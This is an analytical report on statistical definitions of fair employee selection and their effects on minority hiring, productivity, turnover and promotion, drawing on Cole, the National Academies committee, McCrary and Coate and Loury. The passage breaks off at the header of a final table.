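Equal prediction may be impossible to satisfy with a very weak test. Darlington graphed his formulas for a correlation of .2 between group and performance. At that value, a test with a validity of .1 would need a correlation of 2 between group and score, which is impossible because no correlation can exceed 1.

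### When the test predicts better for one group

Darlington's formulas assume that the test works equally well in both groups, but in Cole's Cases C and D it does not. In Case C, the validity is .2 for the minority group and .7 for the majority. The groups have the same average scores and the same average performance, so the formulas would suggest no conflict. In Case D, the validities are .4 and .6, and the minority group also performs one standard deviation worse on average. Su (1976), in *A Decision Theory Approach to the Problem of Fair Selection*, lists the cutoffs that each definition produces in these cases. The average performance in the table follows from those cutoffs.

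| Rule | Case C: minority applicants hired, of 100 | Case C: average performance | Case D: minority applicants hired, of 100 | Case D: average performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal prediction | 1 | 0.89 | 0 | 0.76 |
| Equal risk | 0 | 0.89 | 0 | 0.76 |
| Constant ratio | 20 | 0.84 | 7 | 0.71 |
| Conditional probability | 27 | 0.80 | 17 | 0.62 |
| Equal selection rates | 20 | 0.84 | 20 | 0.58 |

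In Case C, conditional probability now produces more minority hires than equal selection rates do. It also reduces productivity the most, losing 10 percent of the gain from testing, compared with 6 percent under equal selection rates. As in the earlier example of a test that predicts poorly for the minority group, the employer has to hire more minority applicants to find the able ones. Equal risk is slightly stricter than equal prediction here, with a minority cutoff of 3.24 standard deviations instead of 2.38.

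Cole argued that conditional probability would not dramatically reduce the success rate of the people hired. Compared with equal risk, it lowers that rate from 88 to 81 percent in Case C and from 81 to 75 percent in Case D. Cole's description is fair for Case C, but in Case D the employer gives up 15 percent of the gain from testing under conditional probability and 19 percent under equal selection rates. Under equal selection rates, its minority hires would average 0.44 standard deviations below the majority average, and its majority hires 0.84 above it. These effects are large because the performance gap in Case D is more than twice the gap researchers usually find between Black and white workers, so the case is best read as an upper limit.

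Finding a test that predicts well for the minority group would not be enough. In Case E, Cole reversed the validities of Case D, making the test more accurate for minority applicants, but kept the performance gap. Equal prediction then produced two minority hires, while conditional probability produced ten.

All these rules protect whichever group scores lower, even if it is the majority. When Cole ran Case B with the groups exchanged, so that the smaller group had the higher scores, a single cutoff admitted 46 percent of the minority applicants. The constant ratio rule reduced this to 29 percent, conditional probability to 24 percent and equal selection rates to 20 percent. Su cites Petersen and Novick's observation that Japanese or Chinese Americans would find it harder to get in under Thorndike's or Cole's rule.

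Su used the cutoffs to work out what an employer would have to value to choose each rule. Suppose an employer considers hiring someone who fails, from either group, as bad as rejecting an able majority applicant. It would then choose Cole's cutoffs in Case B only if it considered rejecting an able minority applicant about 1.7 times as bad. The figure is 4.8 in Case D and 0.4 in the reversed Case B, where the employer would be treating able minority applicants as less important than able majority ones. Few employers' values would vary so much with the statistics of their applicant pool, which is a good reason to treat conditional probability as a rule about chances of being hired, not as a measure of how much the employer cares about minority hiring.

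### Referral rules at the Employment Service

The National Academies committee compared four ways of referring job seekers to employers, using figures from its studies of the General Aptitude Test Battery. In its simpler scenario, minority applicants make up 30 percent of the pool and score 0.9 standard deviations lower on average than majority applicants. The test has a validity of .2 in both groups, and employment offices refer 20 percent of majority applicants. The committee measured expected performance by the correlation between adjusted scores and performance in the whole pool, because under certain assumptions the gain from testing is proportional to that correlation.

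| Referral rule | Correlation with performance | Minority applicants referred |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking by raw score | .22 | 4% |
| Performance-based adjustment | .20 | 19% |
| Within-group ranking | .20 | 20% |

The committee described the loss from adjusting scores as a 10 percent drop in the correlation, but rounding exaggerates the drop. Under the committee's assumptions, the correlation falls from .216 to .199, which is less than 8 percent. A direct calculation for an employer that hires one applicant in five gives a loss of 7 percent, very close to the 6 percent in Case B, although the test in Case B is much more valid.

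In the other scenario, the test overpredicts minority performance. Minority workers who score at the majority's average perform 0.2 standard deviations worse than majority workers with the same score, and the test's validity is .15 for the minority group and .20 for the majority. Ranking by raw score refers 3 percent of minority applicants, and ranking within groups refers 18 percent. The correlation falls from .23 to .18, a loss of more than 20 percent. The loss from hiring by quota triples because every additional minority hire performs worse than the common regression line predicts.

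The loss in expected performance from equal selection rates depends more on which scenario is closer to the truth than on the validity of the test. The committee was reluctant to rely on the less favorable scenario because the studies behind it were small and the supervisors might have been biased. The median overprediction of 0.13 standard deviations in the committee's 72 studies suggests a loss between those in the two scenarios. The committee concluded that the adverse impact of ranking by raw score was "out of all proportion" to the gains in expected performance. Its simpler scenario supports this conclusion well. The less favorable one supports it less clearly, though ranking by raw score would still refer minority applicants at less than a fifth of the majority's rate.

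The fourth rule, which sets a low cutoff and chooses at random among applicants who pass, reduced the correlation to .13 with one cutoff and .09 with a lower one. Employers using it would lose 40 to 60 percent of the benefit of testing.

John and Ronda Hunter reached an even more lopsided result in 1984. They estimated that hiring by ability within racial quotas would reduce the value of testing by 5 percent, whereas a low cutoff would reduce it by 83 percent. Simple arithmetic shows how a low cutoff can lose so much. If an employer hires the top tenth of its applicants, their scores average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. If it instead picks at random from everyone above −1 standard deviation, its hires average 0.29, and it loses 84 percent of the benefit. In Case B, the same low cutoff loses 72 percent of the gain, while the constant ratio produces as many minority hires and loses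 only 2 percent.

### Changing the predictors instead of the cutoffs

An employer that does not want separate cutoffs can look for predictors on which the groups differ less. De Corte and Lievens illustrate this with an example in which a quarter of the applicants belong to the minority group and the employer hires one in ten applicants. The gap between majority and minority applicants is 1.00 standard deviation on a cognitive ability test, 0.33 on a questionnaire about past experience (known as biodata), 0.23 on a structured interview and 0.09 on a measure of conscientiousness.

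If the employer weights the predictors to forecast performance as well as possible, its hires average 0.83 standard deviations above the majority's average, but the minority selection rate is 26 percent of the majority's. Weights designed to reduce adverse impact, which count a high ability score slightly against an applicant, raise that ratio to 76 percent but lower the hires' average performance to 0.65.

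If the employer kept the weights that best forecast performance and hired the top tenth of each group, De Corte and Lievens's formula gives an average performance of 0.80 and equal selection rates, though they do not calculate this case themselves. Compared with the same weights and a single cutoff, this loses about 4 percent of the gain over random hiring. The weights that reduce adverse impact lose 19 percent and still leave the minority selection rate below four-fifths of the majority's. An employer that avoids treating applicants differently by race therefore gives up much more performance for a similar amount of minority hiring, because it also discards information about who within each group would perform well. An employer using the weights that reduce adverse impact would have to hire at least 20 percent of all applicants to satisfy the four-fifths guideline, compared with 86 percent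 using the best forecasting weights and a single cutoff.

The example uses validities that are uncorrected for imperfect data, and De Corte and Lievens offer it mainly to demonstrate their method. It assumes that the employer uses all four predictors at once, but many employers screen applicants with one test and give a second only to those who pass. In *Multi-stage selection strategies* (1996), Paul Sackett and Philip Roth simulated 14 such rules, using two valid predictors with different gaps between groups. Some of the rules ranked applicants within their own group. The rules differed markedly in performance and minority hiring, but they had no simple ranking, because the effect of selecting in stages depended on how many applicants the employer rejected at each stage.

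These calculations give averages for very large applicant pools. An employer with fewer than 20 applicants will on average do worse than the formula predicts. Chance also makes fairness hard to measure in a small group. In Lewis's simulation, where the groups differed only by chance, Thorndike's ratio of hiring to success in a minority sample of 100 ranged from 0.87 to 1.14 times the ratio in the full sample of 1,000. An employer with 100 minority applicants could easily see a gap of 5 percent even if its selection was fair, but the gap that a single cutoff produces in Case B is far larger than chance would produce.

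### Whether testing reduces minority hiring

The comparisons so far start from random hiring or from a single cutoff on a test. Employers that adopt a test were already choosing applicants some other way, usually by interview. Whether the test reduces minority hiring therefore depends on how minority applicants fared under that earlier method.

Autor and Scarborough (2004), in *Will Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?*, studied a national retail chain that introduced a personality test in its 1,363 stores over the year from June 1999. Store managers had previously relied on short paper applications and interviews. Under the new system, applicants answered 100 items at a computer, and managers received a color code showing whether the score fell in the bottom quarter, the next quarter or the top half. Managers still interviewed applicants and made the decision, but they hired almost nobody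 from the bottom quarter. Because stores received the system at different times, the researchers could compare stores that had it with stores that did not have it yet. They had records of 33,924 hires, of whom 8,363 had taken the test.

Black applicants scored 0.19 standard deviations lower on the test than white applicants, and Hispanic applicants scored 0.12 lower. Because stores hired only about 9 percent of applicants, a store that switched from hiring at equal rates to ranking by the test alone would have hired Black applicants at about 70 percent of the white rate. But the racial mix of hires did not change. The people hired with the test stayed 10 to 12 percent longer, with similar gains for white and minority workers.

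Autor and Scarborough explain this with a model in which an employer combines what it knows about a group's average with what it learns about the individual. If interviews are unbiased, they already reflect any real difference in average productivity between groups. An unbiased test then helps the employer distinguish stronger from weaker applicants within each group, without lowering its estimate of minority applicants as a group. The model predicts a slight increase in minority hiring, because an employer with more information about individuals relies less on group averages.

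In Case B, an employer that used interviews with a validity of .3 and adjusted its forecasts for the groups' average performance would hire about one minority applicant, because interviews seldom provide enough information about anyone to outweigh the group average. If it switched to a test with a validity of .5, it would hire four, and average performance would rise from 0.38 to 0.64. An employer that switched from a lottery to the same test would go from 20 minority hires to four. Testing reduces minority hiring when it replaces a method more favorable to minority applicants, such as a lottery, a low cutoff or a quota.

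The study is strong evidence that a valid test need not reduce minority hiring, but it does not show that an ability test would be as harmless. The score gap on ability tests is about five times as large as on this personality test. Job tenure is also an incomplete measure of productivity, even in stores where half the workers left within 99 days. The company had not kept its paper applications, so Autor and Scarborough could measure the racial mix of hires but not each group's selection rate before the test was introduced. They also conclude that both the interviews and the test were unbiased in absolute terms, but this depends on a simulation with assumed distributions. The data show more directly that the test was no more biased than the interviews.

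An employer can also lose productivity by misreading its information, and a quota can then help. Vitalii Emelianov and colleagues have analyzed selection when evaluations are noisier for one group than for another. Suppose that two groups of equal size have the same distribution of ability, with a standard deviation of 1, and that the employer's ratings contain random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 in one group and 1.5 in the other. If the employer hires the top 20 percent by rating, it takes too many people from the group with noisier ratings, because larger errors produce more very high ratings. The hires' average ability is 0.95 standard deviations above the mean. Hiring the top 20 percent of each group raises that to 1.01. Correctly discounting the noisier ratings would raise it further, to 1.03, so the quota helps only because the employer didn't discount them.

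Biased evaluators distort the ranking more directly. Jay Hardy and colleagues simulated how much productivity employers lose this way. A bias against minority applicants has the same effect as giving Darlington's bonus to the majority, so the loss can be calculated in the same way. In a pool like Case B but with two equally able groups, if evaluators mark every minority applicant down by 0.3 standard deviations, the employer hires 14 percent of the minority applicants and 22 percent of the majority, and loses less than 1 percent of the gain from selection. The bias is serious for the rejected applicants, but the employer would hardly notice it in its output, so concern for productivity alone gives employers only a weak incentive to find and remove small biases.

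### Newer estimates of validity and score gaps

Case B's validity of .5 was a common estimate for ability tests when researchers did much of this work. In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier researchers had overcorrected for range restriction, and they lowered the estimated average validity of cognitive ability tests from .51 to .31. The new estimate is almost the same as the National Academies committee's 1989 estimate of .30. Sackett's group also used a smaller score gap between Black and white test takers, about 0.8 standard deviations instead of 1.

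The size of the gap is less certain. Bobko and Roth (2013) describe widespread confusion about how large it is on selection tests, which they attribute largely to statistical biases in the published estimates. Prior screening is one source of bias, and De Corte and Lievens show how large its effect can be. If two groups differ by 0.98 standard deviations on one test and 0.52 on another, and the tests have a correlation of .38, keeping only the top tenth on the first test shrinks the gap on the second to 0.20 among the remaining applicants. A researcher who studied only them would conclude that the second test has little adverse impact, but an employer that gave it to all applicants would find the full gap of 0.52.

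The next table repeats the calculation for Case B with a validity of .3 and a score gap of 0.8. Everything else stays the same, including the single regression line, so the performance gap is 0.24 standard deviations, close to the average of 0.27 that McKay and McDaniel found among actual workers.

| Rule | Minority hires, original Case B | Share of gain lost, original Case B | Minority hires, newer estimates | Share of gain lost, newer estimates |
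|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal prediction or equal risk | 4 | none | 6 | none |
| Constant ratio | 13 | 2% | 17 | 3% |
| Conditional probability | 16 | 4% | 19 | 4% |
| Equal selection rates | 20 | 6% | 20 | 4% |

The choice among the constant ratio, conditional probability and equal selection rates, which took up much of the debate in the 1970s, now changes the number of minority hires by only three per 100 jobs. Using equal prediction instead of any of them still changes it by at least ten.

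Lower validity also makes every form of test-based selection less valuable. Under equal prediction, the gain over random hiring falls from 0.74 to 0.44 standard deviations. Equal selection rates reduce average performance by 0.02 standard deviations, compared with 0.04 or 0.05 in the original Case B. Where supervisors rate the work, the common regression line probably overpredicts minority performance by a tenth of a standard deviation. In that case, the reduction is 0.03, and the share of the gain lost rises from 4 to 7 percent.

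According to *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods*, the dollar value of a selection method rises with how much workers differ in output, and if all workers performed the same, it would not matter whom an employer hired. If one standard deviation of performance were worth $20,000 a year, testing with a single cutoff would be worth about $9,000 a year for each person hired. Switching to equal selection rates would reduce that by $350 to $650.

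## Effects over years of hiring and turnover

A new hiring rule applies only to future hires. In Case B, an employer that replaces a single cutoff with equal selection rates immediately goes from 4 minority hires in every 100 to 20, but most of the people it hired under the old rule are still there. The more of them leave each year, the faster the workforce changes. Its eventual makeup also depends on which employees leave and which ones the employer promotes.

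James Ledvinka studied this problem alone in 1979, with Markos and Ladd in 1982, and with Brian Steffy in 1989. Only the publisher's subscribers can read the full text of the 1989 paper. This report does not include the methods or results of any of the three papers. The calculations below continue Case B as illustrations and do not reconstruct the papers' findings.

### How fast a workforce changes

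Suppose that a fixed share q of employees leaves each year, that the employer fills every vacancy, and that a share h of the new hires belongs to the minority group. If minority employees make up a share s of the workforce now, then

next year's share = (1 − q)s + qh

The first term counts the minority employees who stay, and the second counts those who arrive. Each year closes a fraction q of the remaining gap between s and h. Starting from a share s₀,

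share after t years = h + (s₀ − h)(1 − q)ᵗ

Since (1 − q)ᵗ shrinks toward zero, the workforce converges on the minority share of hires, whatever its composition at the start.

Suppose the employer in Case B has long used a single cutoff, so 4.4 percent of its workforce belongs to the minority group. Suppose also that 20 percent of employees leave each year. If the employer switches to equal selection rates, the minority share of its workforce next year is 0.8 × 4.4 + 0.2 × 20, or 7.5 percent. If leavers are typical of the workforce and nobody's performance changes with experience, average performance follows the same formula, with the new hires' average performance in place of h.

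| Rule in Case B | Minority share of hires | Share of workforce after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | Average performance after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal prediction or equal risk | 4.4% | 4.4% | 4.4% | 4.4% | 0.64 |
| Constant ratio | 13.4% | 6.2% | 10.5% | 12.4% | 0.63 |
| Conditional probability | 16.4% | 6.8% | 12.5% | 15.1% | 0.62 |
| Equal selection rates | 20.0% | 7.5% | 14.9% | 18.3% | 0.60 |

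After ten years, each rule has produced 89 percent of its eventual effect. The loss in productivity grows just as gradually. Under equal selection rates, it is about 0.01 standard deviations after one year and 0.04 after ten.

Conversely, an employer that has been hiring by lottery starts with a workforce that is 20 percent minority and performs at −0.10, the average of all applicants. If it adopts the test with a single cutoff, average performance rises to 0.56 after ten years and the minority share falls to 6 percent. With equal selection rates, performance rises to 0.52 and the share stays at 20 percent.

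The speed of all these changes depends on turnover. When 20 percent of employees leave each year, half of the gap closes in about three years. When 4 percent leave, that takes 17 years, and the workforce of an employer that switches to equal selection rates is only 9.6 percent minority after ten years. Growth speeds up the change because the employer hires more people than it loses. With 20 percent turnover and equal selection rates, the minority share after ten years is 19.0 percent if the workforce grows by 5 percent a year and 17.2 percent if it shrinks by 5 percent a year.

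Layoffs can reverse part of the gain if the newest employees lose their jobs first. Five years after the switch, the workforce is 14.9 percent minority. If the employer then lays off the most recently hired fifth of its staff, who are 20 percent minority, the minority share drops to 13.6 percent.

The formula also assumes that every employee is equally likely to leave. In practice, the same jobs may fall vacant repeatedly while long-serving employees stay. In an extreme case, 20 of an employer's 100 jobs change hands every year and nobody ever leaves the other 80. Annual turnover is still 20 percent, but the minority share reaches 7.5 percent after one year and then stops rising. Real workforces lie between this extreme and the formula's assumption. Hom, Roberson and Ellis (2008), in *Challenging Conventional Wisdom about Employee Turnover*, examined quit statistics for 475,458 professionals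 and managers in 20 corporations and found a nonlinear relation between tenure and quitting. A forecast based on one average turnover rate can therefore be misleading.

### Police departments under hiring quotas

Police departments provide a real-world test of the formula. From 1969 on, Black applicants and officers brought dozens of class actions against them, nearly always over the entrance examination. Departments usually had to hire in order of examination score, and the gaps between Black and white applicants' results were large. In Detroit, 81 percent of white applicants and 44 percent of Black applicants passed the examinations of 1967–1971. When a department lost its case and failed to produce an acceptable test, the judge often imposed a quota.

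McCrary (2003), in *The Effect of Court-Ordered Hiring Quotas*, uses essentially the same equation to relate hiring to the racial makeup of a police force. He used personnel records from Chicago, where a federal court imposed an interim quota in 1974 and an ongoing one in 1976. Black recruits made up about 10 percent of new officers in 1971–1973. Their share rose to 40 percent by 1975 and averaged 32 percent through 1990. But only about 4 percent of officers left each year, so the force changed slowly, from 16.3 percent Black in 1974 to about 25 percent in 1997.

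The formula comes close to that result. At 4 percent annual turnover, 61 percent of the gap in Black share between the old force and the new hires should close in 23 years. The gap was 16.1 percentage points, so the Black share should have risen by 9.8 points, and it rose by 8.8. The city was about 40 percent Black by 1980, and a department whose new hires are always 32 percent Black will never reach that share.

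McCrary also studied 314 large municipal departments, about a third of which faced a class action. He estimates that the suits raised the Black share of the average sued department by 8 to 12 percentage points over 25 years. Because turnover was low, this implies that the Black share of new hires was 12 to 19 points above that of the old force. In the version published in 2007, he estimates the effect on new hires at 14 points.

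Some of the change might have happened without the suits, because plaintiffs chose large departments whose Black share was far below the city's, and these had the most room to catch up. Between 1970 and 1999, the average shortfall fell from 17 to 9 points in sued departments. In 34 departments that began with a similar shortfall but were never sued, it fell only from 17 to 15. This comparison suggests that the suits had an effect, although the two groups diverged only in the 1990s. Low turnover would produce such a delay. The comparison may understate the effect, because some of the departments that were never sued may have hired more Black officers to avoid a suit. Among the cities with records from the 1960s, the shortfall in sued departments was steady or widening in the decade before the suits, so the later gains did not continue an earlier trend. *The Impact of Affirmative Action Litigation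 on Police Killings of Civilians*, a more recent working paper, also finds more diverse departments 25 years after litigation.

The effect on performance is harder to detect. McCrary found little evidence that the suits increased crime, and in 2007 he described the evidence on police performance as mixed. *The Effect of Court-Ordered Hiring Guidelines on Teacher Composition and Student Achievement* (DuBois and Schanzenbach, 2017) found that a court-ordered policy raised the Black share of new teachers and of all teachers in a school district, with no measurable effect on students' achievement.

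These results are stronger evidence against a large loss of productivity than against a small one. At the turnover rate of a police force, a switch to equal selection rates in Case B would lower average performance by about 0.03 standard deviations after 25 years. Nobody could expect to detect such a change in a city's crime rate, which depends on much besides its police officers. The result also depends on what counts as good police work. The working paper on police killings found that the threat of litigation reduced killings of non-White civilians in the long run, an outcome that neither an entrance examination nor a crime rate measures.

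### When one group leaves faster

Equal hiring rates do not produce equal representation if one group leaves sooner. Suppose that an employer hires 100 people a year, 20 of them from the minority group, and that 25 percent of minority employees and 20 percent of majority employees leave each year. The workforce settles when departures from each group equal arrivals:

minority employees: 20 / 0.25 = 80

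majority employees: 80 / 0.20 = 400

The minority share is then 80 out of 480, or 16.7 percent, although the employer still hires 20 percent of each group's applicants. With the same exit rates, the share settles at 13.6 percent under conditional probability and 11.0 percent under the constant ratio. To keep its workforce 20 percent minority, the employer would have to take about 24 of every 100 hires from the minority group. In Case B, that means hiring 24 percent of minority applicants and 19 percent of majority applicants.

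Barabás and Szigeti, in *Collectivizing Justice*, derive the path as well as the end point. If H is the number of hires per year as a fraction of the workforce, and q₁ and q₂ are the minority and majority exit rates, then

yearly change in s = H(h − s) − s(1 − s)(q₁ − q₂)

Hiring moves the share toward h, while unequal exit rates move it away. In the example, these opposing effects are each about 0.7 percentage points a year when the share is 16.7 percent, so the share stays at that level.

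Barabás and Szigeti mainly study what happens if people quit because they are in a small minority. In their main example, new hires amount to a tenth of the workforce each year, and half of them are women. When few of their colleagues are women, women quit at a rate of up to 35 percent a year, on top of retirements. This extra quitting drops sharply once women's share of the workforce passes about 30 percent. If women start below 32 percent of the workforce, their share settles at 12 percent despite equal hiring. Raising women to 60 percent of hires lifts that share only to about 15 percent. To escape this low share by hiring alone, the employer would have to make women more than 87 percent of its hires. But if it also makes the workplace more welcoming, so that the extra quitting drops off at a share of 20 percent, 60 percent of hires is enough.

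A much weaker version of this effect can still widen the gap between the results of the fairness definitions. Suppose that minority employees in Case B leave at 30 percent a year while they make up less than 12 percent of the workforce, and at the ordinary 20 percent once they pass that level. Under equal selection rates, their share would approach 14.3 percent even at the higher exit rate, so it passes 12 percent and then rises toward 20 percent. Under the constant ratio, it approaches 9.4 percent and never reaches the threshold. The long-run gap between the two rules is nearly 11 percentage points, compared with about 7 if everyone left at the same rate.

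Barabás and Szigeti go too far in concluding that quotas are often unavoidable in practice for anyone who wants better representation. They chose their quit rates for illustration and did not estimate them from a workforce. They also acknowledge that the trap depends on the shape of the quit-rate curve. Quitting has to stay high over a range of small shares and then fall steeply, and a straight-line decline would not produce a trap.

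Research on the shape of the curve partly supports them. *When is More Better?* reports that employees are less likely to quit as the proportion of people of their own race in the same job rises. The benefit was greatest for groups with very small representation. This confirms that isolation and quitting go together, but it suggests that quitting falls fastest when a group is just starting to grow. If so, each minority hire, from the earliest on, helps the others stay, which makes a trap less likely.

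Whether Black employees leave faster is unsettled. Among professionals and managers in large corporations, Hom and colleagues found that women and minorities quit more often early in their employment, and concluded that this hampers corporate diversity. A study by Adina Sterling, summarized by Columbia Business School, found no overall difference in voluntary turnover between Black and White workers, but their reasons differed. Black workers had a 17 percent higher rate of quitting for lack of resources, while White workers were 11 percent more likely to leave for opportunities that require resources, such as starting a business or returning to school. An employer should therefore check its own exit records before assuming either equal rates or a gap like the one in the example. It should also check why employees leave, because a new hiring rule would not help someone who quits for lack of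 resources.

### Dismissing poor performers

People also leave because they fail at the job, and the hiring rule affects who leaves for this reason. Lewis wrote about air traffic controllers, who had to pass a training program to keep their jobs. She warned that if an employer uses Thorndike's constant ratio and admits minority applicants with lower chances of success, more of them will drop out in training. The federal guidelines apply to retention and promotion as well as hiring, so an employer could remove adverse impact from hiring only to have it reappear in retention or promotion.

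Suppose that everyone hired in Case B who falls short of the pass mark leaves during a trial period, that the employer uses the same rule to replace them, and that those who pass leave at equal rates afterward.

| Rule in Case B | Minority share of hires | Minority share of those who pass the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Equal prediction or equal risk | 4% | 4% |
| Constant ratio | 13% | 11% |
| Conditional probability | 16% | 13% |
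| Equal selection rates | 20% | 16% |

Minority applicants make up 13 percent of all applicants able to do the job. Thorndike's rule gives them that share of the people hired, while Cole's rule gives them that share of the people who remain after the failures have left. Equal selection rates still leave the minority group with more than 13 percent of those who remain. However, minority hires pass the trial at only three-quarters of the majority's rate (59 against 78 percent), so the employer falls short of the four-fifths guideline at that stage.

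A trial period provides much of the productivity benefit of a strict hiring rule. Employees who pass would perform about one standard deviation above the majority average whether the employer used a single cutoff or equal selection rates. The difference between the two rules is about 0.01 standard deviations, compared with 0.04 or 0.05 without the trial. Part of the cost of equal selection rates moves to recruitment and training, since the employer has to hire about 135 people to find 100 who pass, instead of 131 with a single cutoff. The added expense is small for a job someone can learn in a week and larger for air traffic control. Losing a job also harms the people who fail the trial, and the average performance of those who pass does not include that harm.

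This assumes that the employer correctly identifies which workers fail. If supervisors underrate Black workers, some able Black workers will lose their jobs, and a hiring rule that brought them in will have less lasting effect.

Some employers dismiss a fixed percentage of their lowest-rated staff every year, a practice known as "rank and yank". *Effects of Forced Distribution Rating Systems on Workforce Productivity and Potential* (Mead and Sibbing, 2012) simulated this practice over ten years in firms with 1,000 workers, 100 managers and 10 executives. The firms dismissed 5 or 10 percent of staff each year and, in the basic version, filled each vacancy with the highest scorer among five outside applicants. Average potential improved noticeably in the first several years, and improved more when firms dismissed more people. Such gains tend to slow because, once the weakest employees have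 gone, an employer has to dismiss adequate ones to meet its percentage.

Mead and Sibbing did not divide the employees by race, but Giumetti, Schroeder and Switzer (2014), in *Forced distribution rating systems*, simulated the adverse impact of repeated layoffs based on forced distribution ratings. Adverse impact violations were likely to peak in the first year. Over time, adverse impact was higher when firms replaced the people they laid off. A likely reason is that each group of new hires brings back a performance gap that earlier layoffs had narrowed.

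Giumetti and colleagues also found that violations could be more common when they compared the groups' layoff rates instead of their retention rates. In Case B, an employer that had hired at equal selection rates and then dismissed the lowest-performing tenth of its workforce would dismiss about 19 percent of its minority employees and 8 percent of its majority employees. The retention rates would be 81 and 92 percent, a ratio of 0.88, which satisfies the four-fifths guideline, but minority employees would be almost two and a half times as likely to lose their jobs. Their share of the workforce would drop from 20 to 18 percent before any replacements arrived.

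### Promotion from within

Many employers fill senior jobs from their own staff, so a rule for entry-level hiring eventually changes management too. Management changes late because managers are replaced gradually, from a workforce that is itself replaced gradually. Suppose the employer in Case B switches from a single cutoff to equal selection rates, 20 percent of workers and 10 percent of managers leave each year, and workers of both groups are promoted in proportion to their numbers. After ten years, 18.3 percent of workers belong to the minority group, but only 10.8 percent of managers do. The minority share of managers reaches 16.4 percent after 20 years.

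Promotion is rarely proportional, however. If the employer promotes the best-performing tenth of a workforce hired at equal selection rates, minority employees make up 20 percent of those hired but only about 8 percent of those promoted, because the remaining half-standard-deviation gap between the groups has its greatest effect near the top. With a single cutoff at entry, they receive 3.5 percent of the promotions. Compared with a single cutoff, equal selection rates therefore more than quadruple minority hiring but only slightly more than double minority promotions.

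The result also depends on what makes a good manager. Mead and Sibbing assumed in their simulation that managerial potential only partly reflects potential as a worker, with a consistency of 0.5. The minority share of promotions under equal selection rates rises from 8 to about 14 percent if the employer can identify managerial ability directly, that ability correlates at about 0.5 with performance as a worker, and the groups do not differ in the part of it unrelated to that performance. An employer that promotes its best salespeople or carpenters without considering whether they can manage gets worse managers and promotes fewer minority employees.

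Mead and Sibbing also compared filling senior jobs from outside, from inside, and from both. The choice affects minority representation because an employer that promotes from within draws its managers from people it has already hired. If the employer in Case B used a single cutoff at entry and promoted proportionally, its management would stay at 4.4 percent minority. Recruiting managers from outside can raise that figure sooner, but only if the outside candidates include more minority managers than the employer's own staff can supply.

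## Effects when applicants and employers respond

The calculations so far have used the same applicants for the employer in Case B every year, whatever its hiring rule. In practice, a hiring rule also changes what people do before they apply. If a qualification rarely gets members of a group hired, fewer of them will obtain it, and fewer will perform well. Employers will notice and hire still fewer of them. Better hiring prospects can have the opposite effect, so a rule that slightly lowers productivity in one round of hiring could raise or lower it over a generation.

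### A false belief that confirms itself

In *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, Coate and Loury (1993) model this loop with two groups of workers, B and W, that are identical at the start. Each worker decides whether to train, at a cost that varies from person to person. Employers then place each worker in an ordinary job or a better one, and they gain from putting a worker in the better job only if that worker has trained. They cannot observe training, but they know each worker's group and the result of an imperfect test.

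A worker trains if the cost is below

ω × (chance of the better job with training − chance without it)

where ω is what the better job is worth to the worker. Training pays little if the standard is so high that hardly anyone meets it. It also pays little if the standard is so low that almost everyone does.

In their worked example, trained workers either pass the test or get an unclear result, and untrained workers either fail or get an unclear result. The following numbers fit their conditions. Thirty percent of trained workers and 20 percent of untrained workers get unclear results. The better job is worth 0.7 to a worker, and training costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. An employer gains 2 from a trained worker in the better job and loses 3 from an untrained one. With these numbers, an employer will give the better job to a worker with an unclear result only if at least half of the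 worker's group has trained.

Suppose employers believe that more than half of group W has trained and that less than half of group B has. W workers with unclear results get the better job, so training raises a W worker's chance of getting it from 20 to 100 percent. That gain is worth 0.56, so 56 percent of W workers train. B workers with unclear results don't get the better job, so training raises their chance from 0 to 70 percent. That gain is worth 0.49, so 49 percent of them train. Both of the employers' beliefs are therefore correct. About 65 percent of W workers and 34 percent of B workers get the better job, although the groups began with the same abilities and costs.

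This outcome satisfies equal prediction because employers' forecasts are accurate for both groups. A test can therefore pass Cleary's check even when hiring itself causes the difference in performance. No single employer can change this outcome, since workers train before they know which employer they will meet.

### When equal hiring ends the belief and when it preserves it

Coate and Loury next require employers to give the better job to the same share of each group. If B workers are a small minority, say 5 percent of the workforce, the cheapest way to comply is to lower the standard for them and leave the W standard alone. Employers start accepting B workers with unclear results, which makes training more worthwhile. Accepting those workers isn't enough to reach 65 percent, so employers also accept some B workers who fail the test, which makes training less worthwhile.

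With these numbers, the second effect is stronger. The share of B workers who train falls from 49 to 44 percent, and employers end up giving the better job to about a fifth of the B workers who fail. Coate and Loury call this a patronizing equilibrium. Before the rule, every B worker in the better job had trained, but now about a third have not. If the government lifts the rule, employers return to the old standard and B workers lose their gains.

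The result reverses if the numbers change slightly, so that the better job is worth 0.6 instead of 0.7 and employers gain 2.55 instead of 2 from a trained worker. Before the rule, 48 percent of W workers and 42 percent of B workers train. Under equal rates, the share of B workers who train rises to 48 percent. Employers then choose to treat the groups alike, and the government can lift the rule without any loss to B workers.

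The general condition concerns the share of a group that gets the better job at a standard s, once workers have adjusted their training to it:

share(s) = π(s)[1 − F_q(s)] + [1 − π(s)][1 − F_u(s)]

Here π(s) is the proportion who train, and F_q(s) and F_u(s) are the chances that a trained and an untrained worker fall below the standard. If this share always falls as the standard rises, equal shares require equal standards, which produce equal training, so the stereotype cannot persist. But a higher standard can encourage so much training that more of the group ends up in the better job. The same share can then result from a high standard with many trained workers or a low standard with few, and the stereotype may persist.

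As a rough guide, Coate and Loury say that equal hiring will end the stereotype if the test reveals little about training, or if the average worker would find training a poor investment even under the best incentives. In the three-outcome example, the patronizing equilibrium appears when more than half of a group would train if employers accepted unclear results, so it appears at 56 percent but not at 48 percent.

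The bad outcome also requires the minority to be small. In the first example, B workers must make up less than about 9 percent of the workforce. If there are more, employers would rather comply by turning away some W workers whose results are unclear. Case B would not meet that condition, because a fifth of its applicants belong to the minority group.

If the groups start out unequal, a modest preference can do harm even without a false stereotype. If worse schools make training more expensive for B workers and both groups face fairly low standards, a preference gets more B workers into the better job but widens the gap in training. Coate and Loury generally favor paying B workers a bonus for reaching the better job, because it raises the return to training at any standard. But if an employer never gives B workers the better job, a bonus gives them no reason to train, and a hiring requirement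 may be the only way to start.

### The other definitions in the same model

Coate and Loury consider only equal rates, but the other definitions can be applied to their model. The table uses the first example, in which 56 percent of W workers train and employers gain an average of 0.86 per W worker.

| Rule | B workers who train | B workers in the better job | Employers' average gain per B worker |
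|---|---|---|---|
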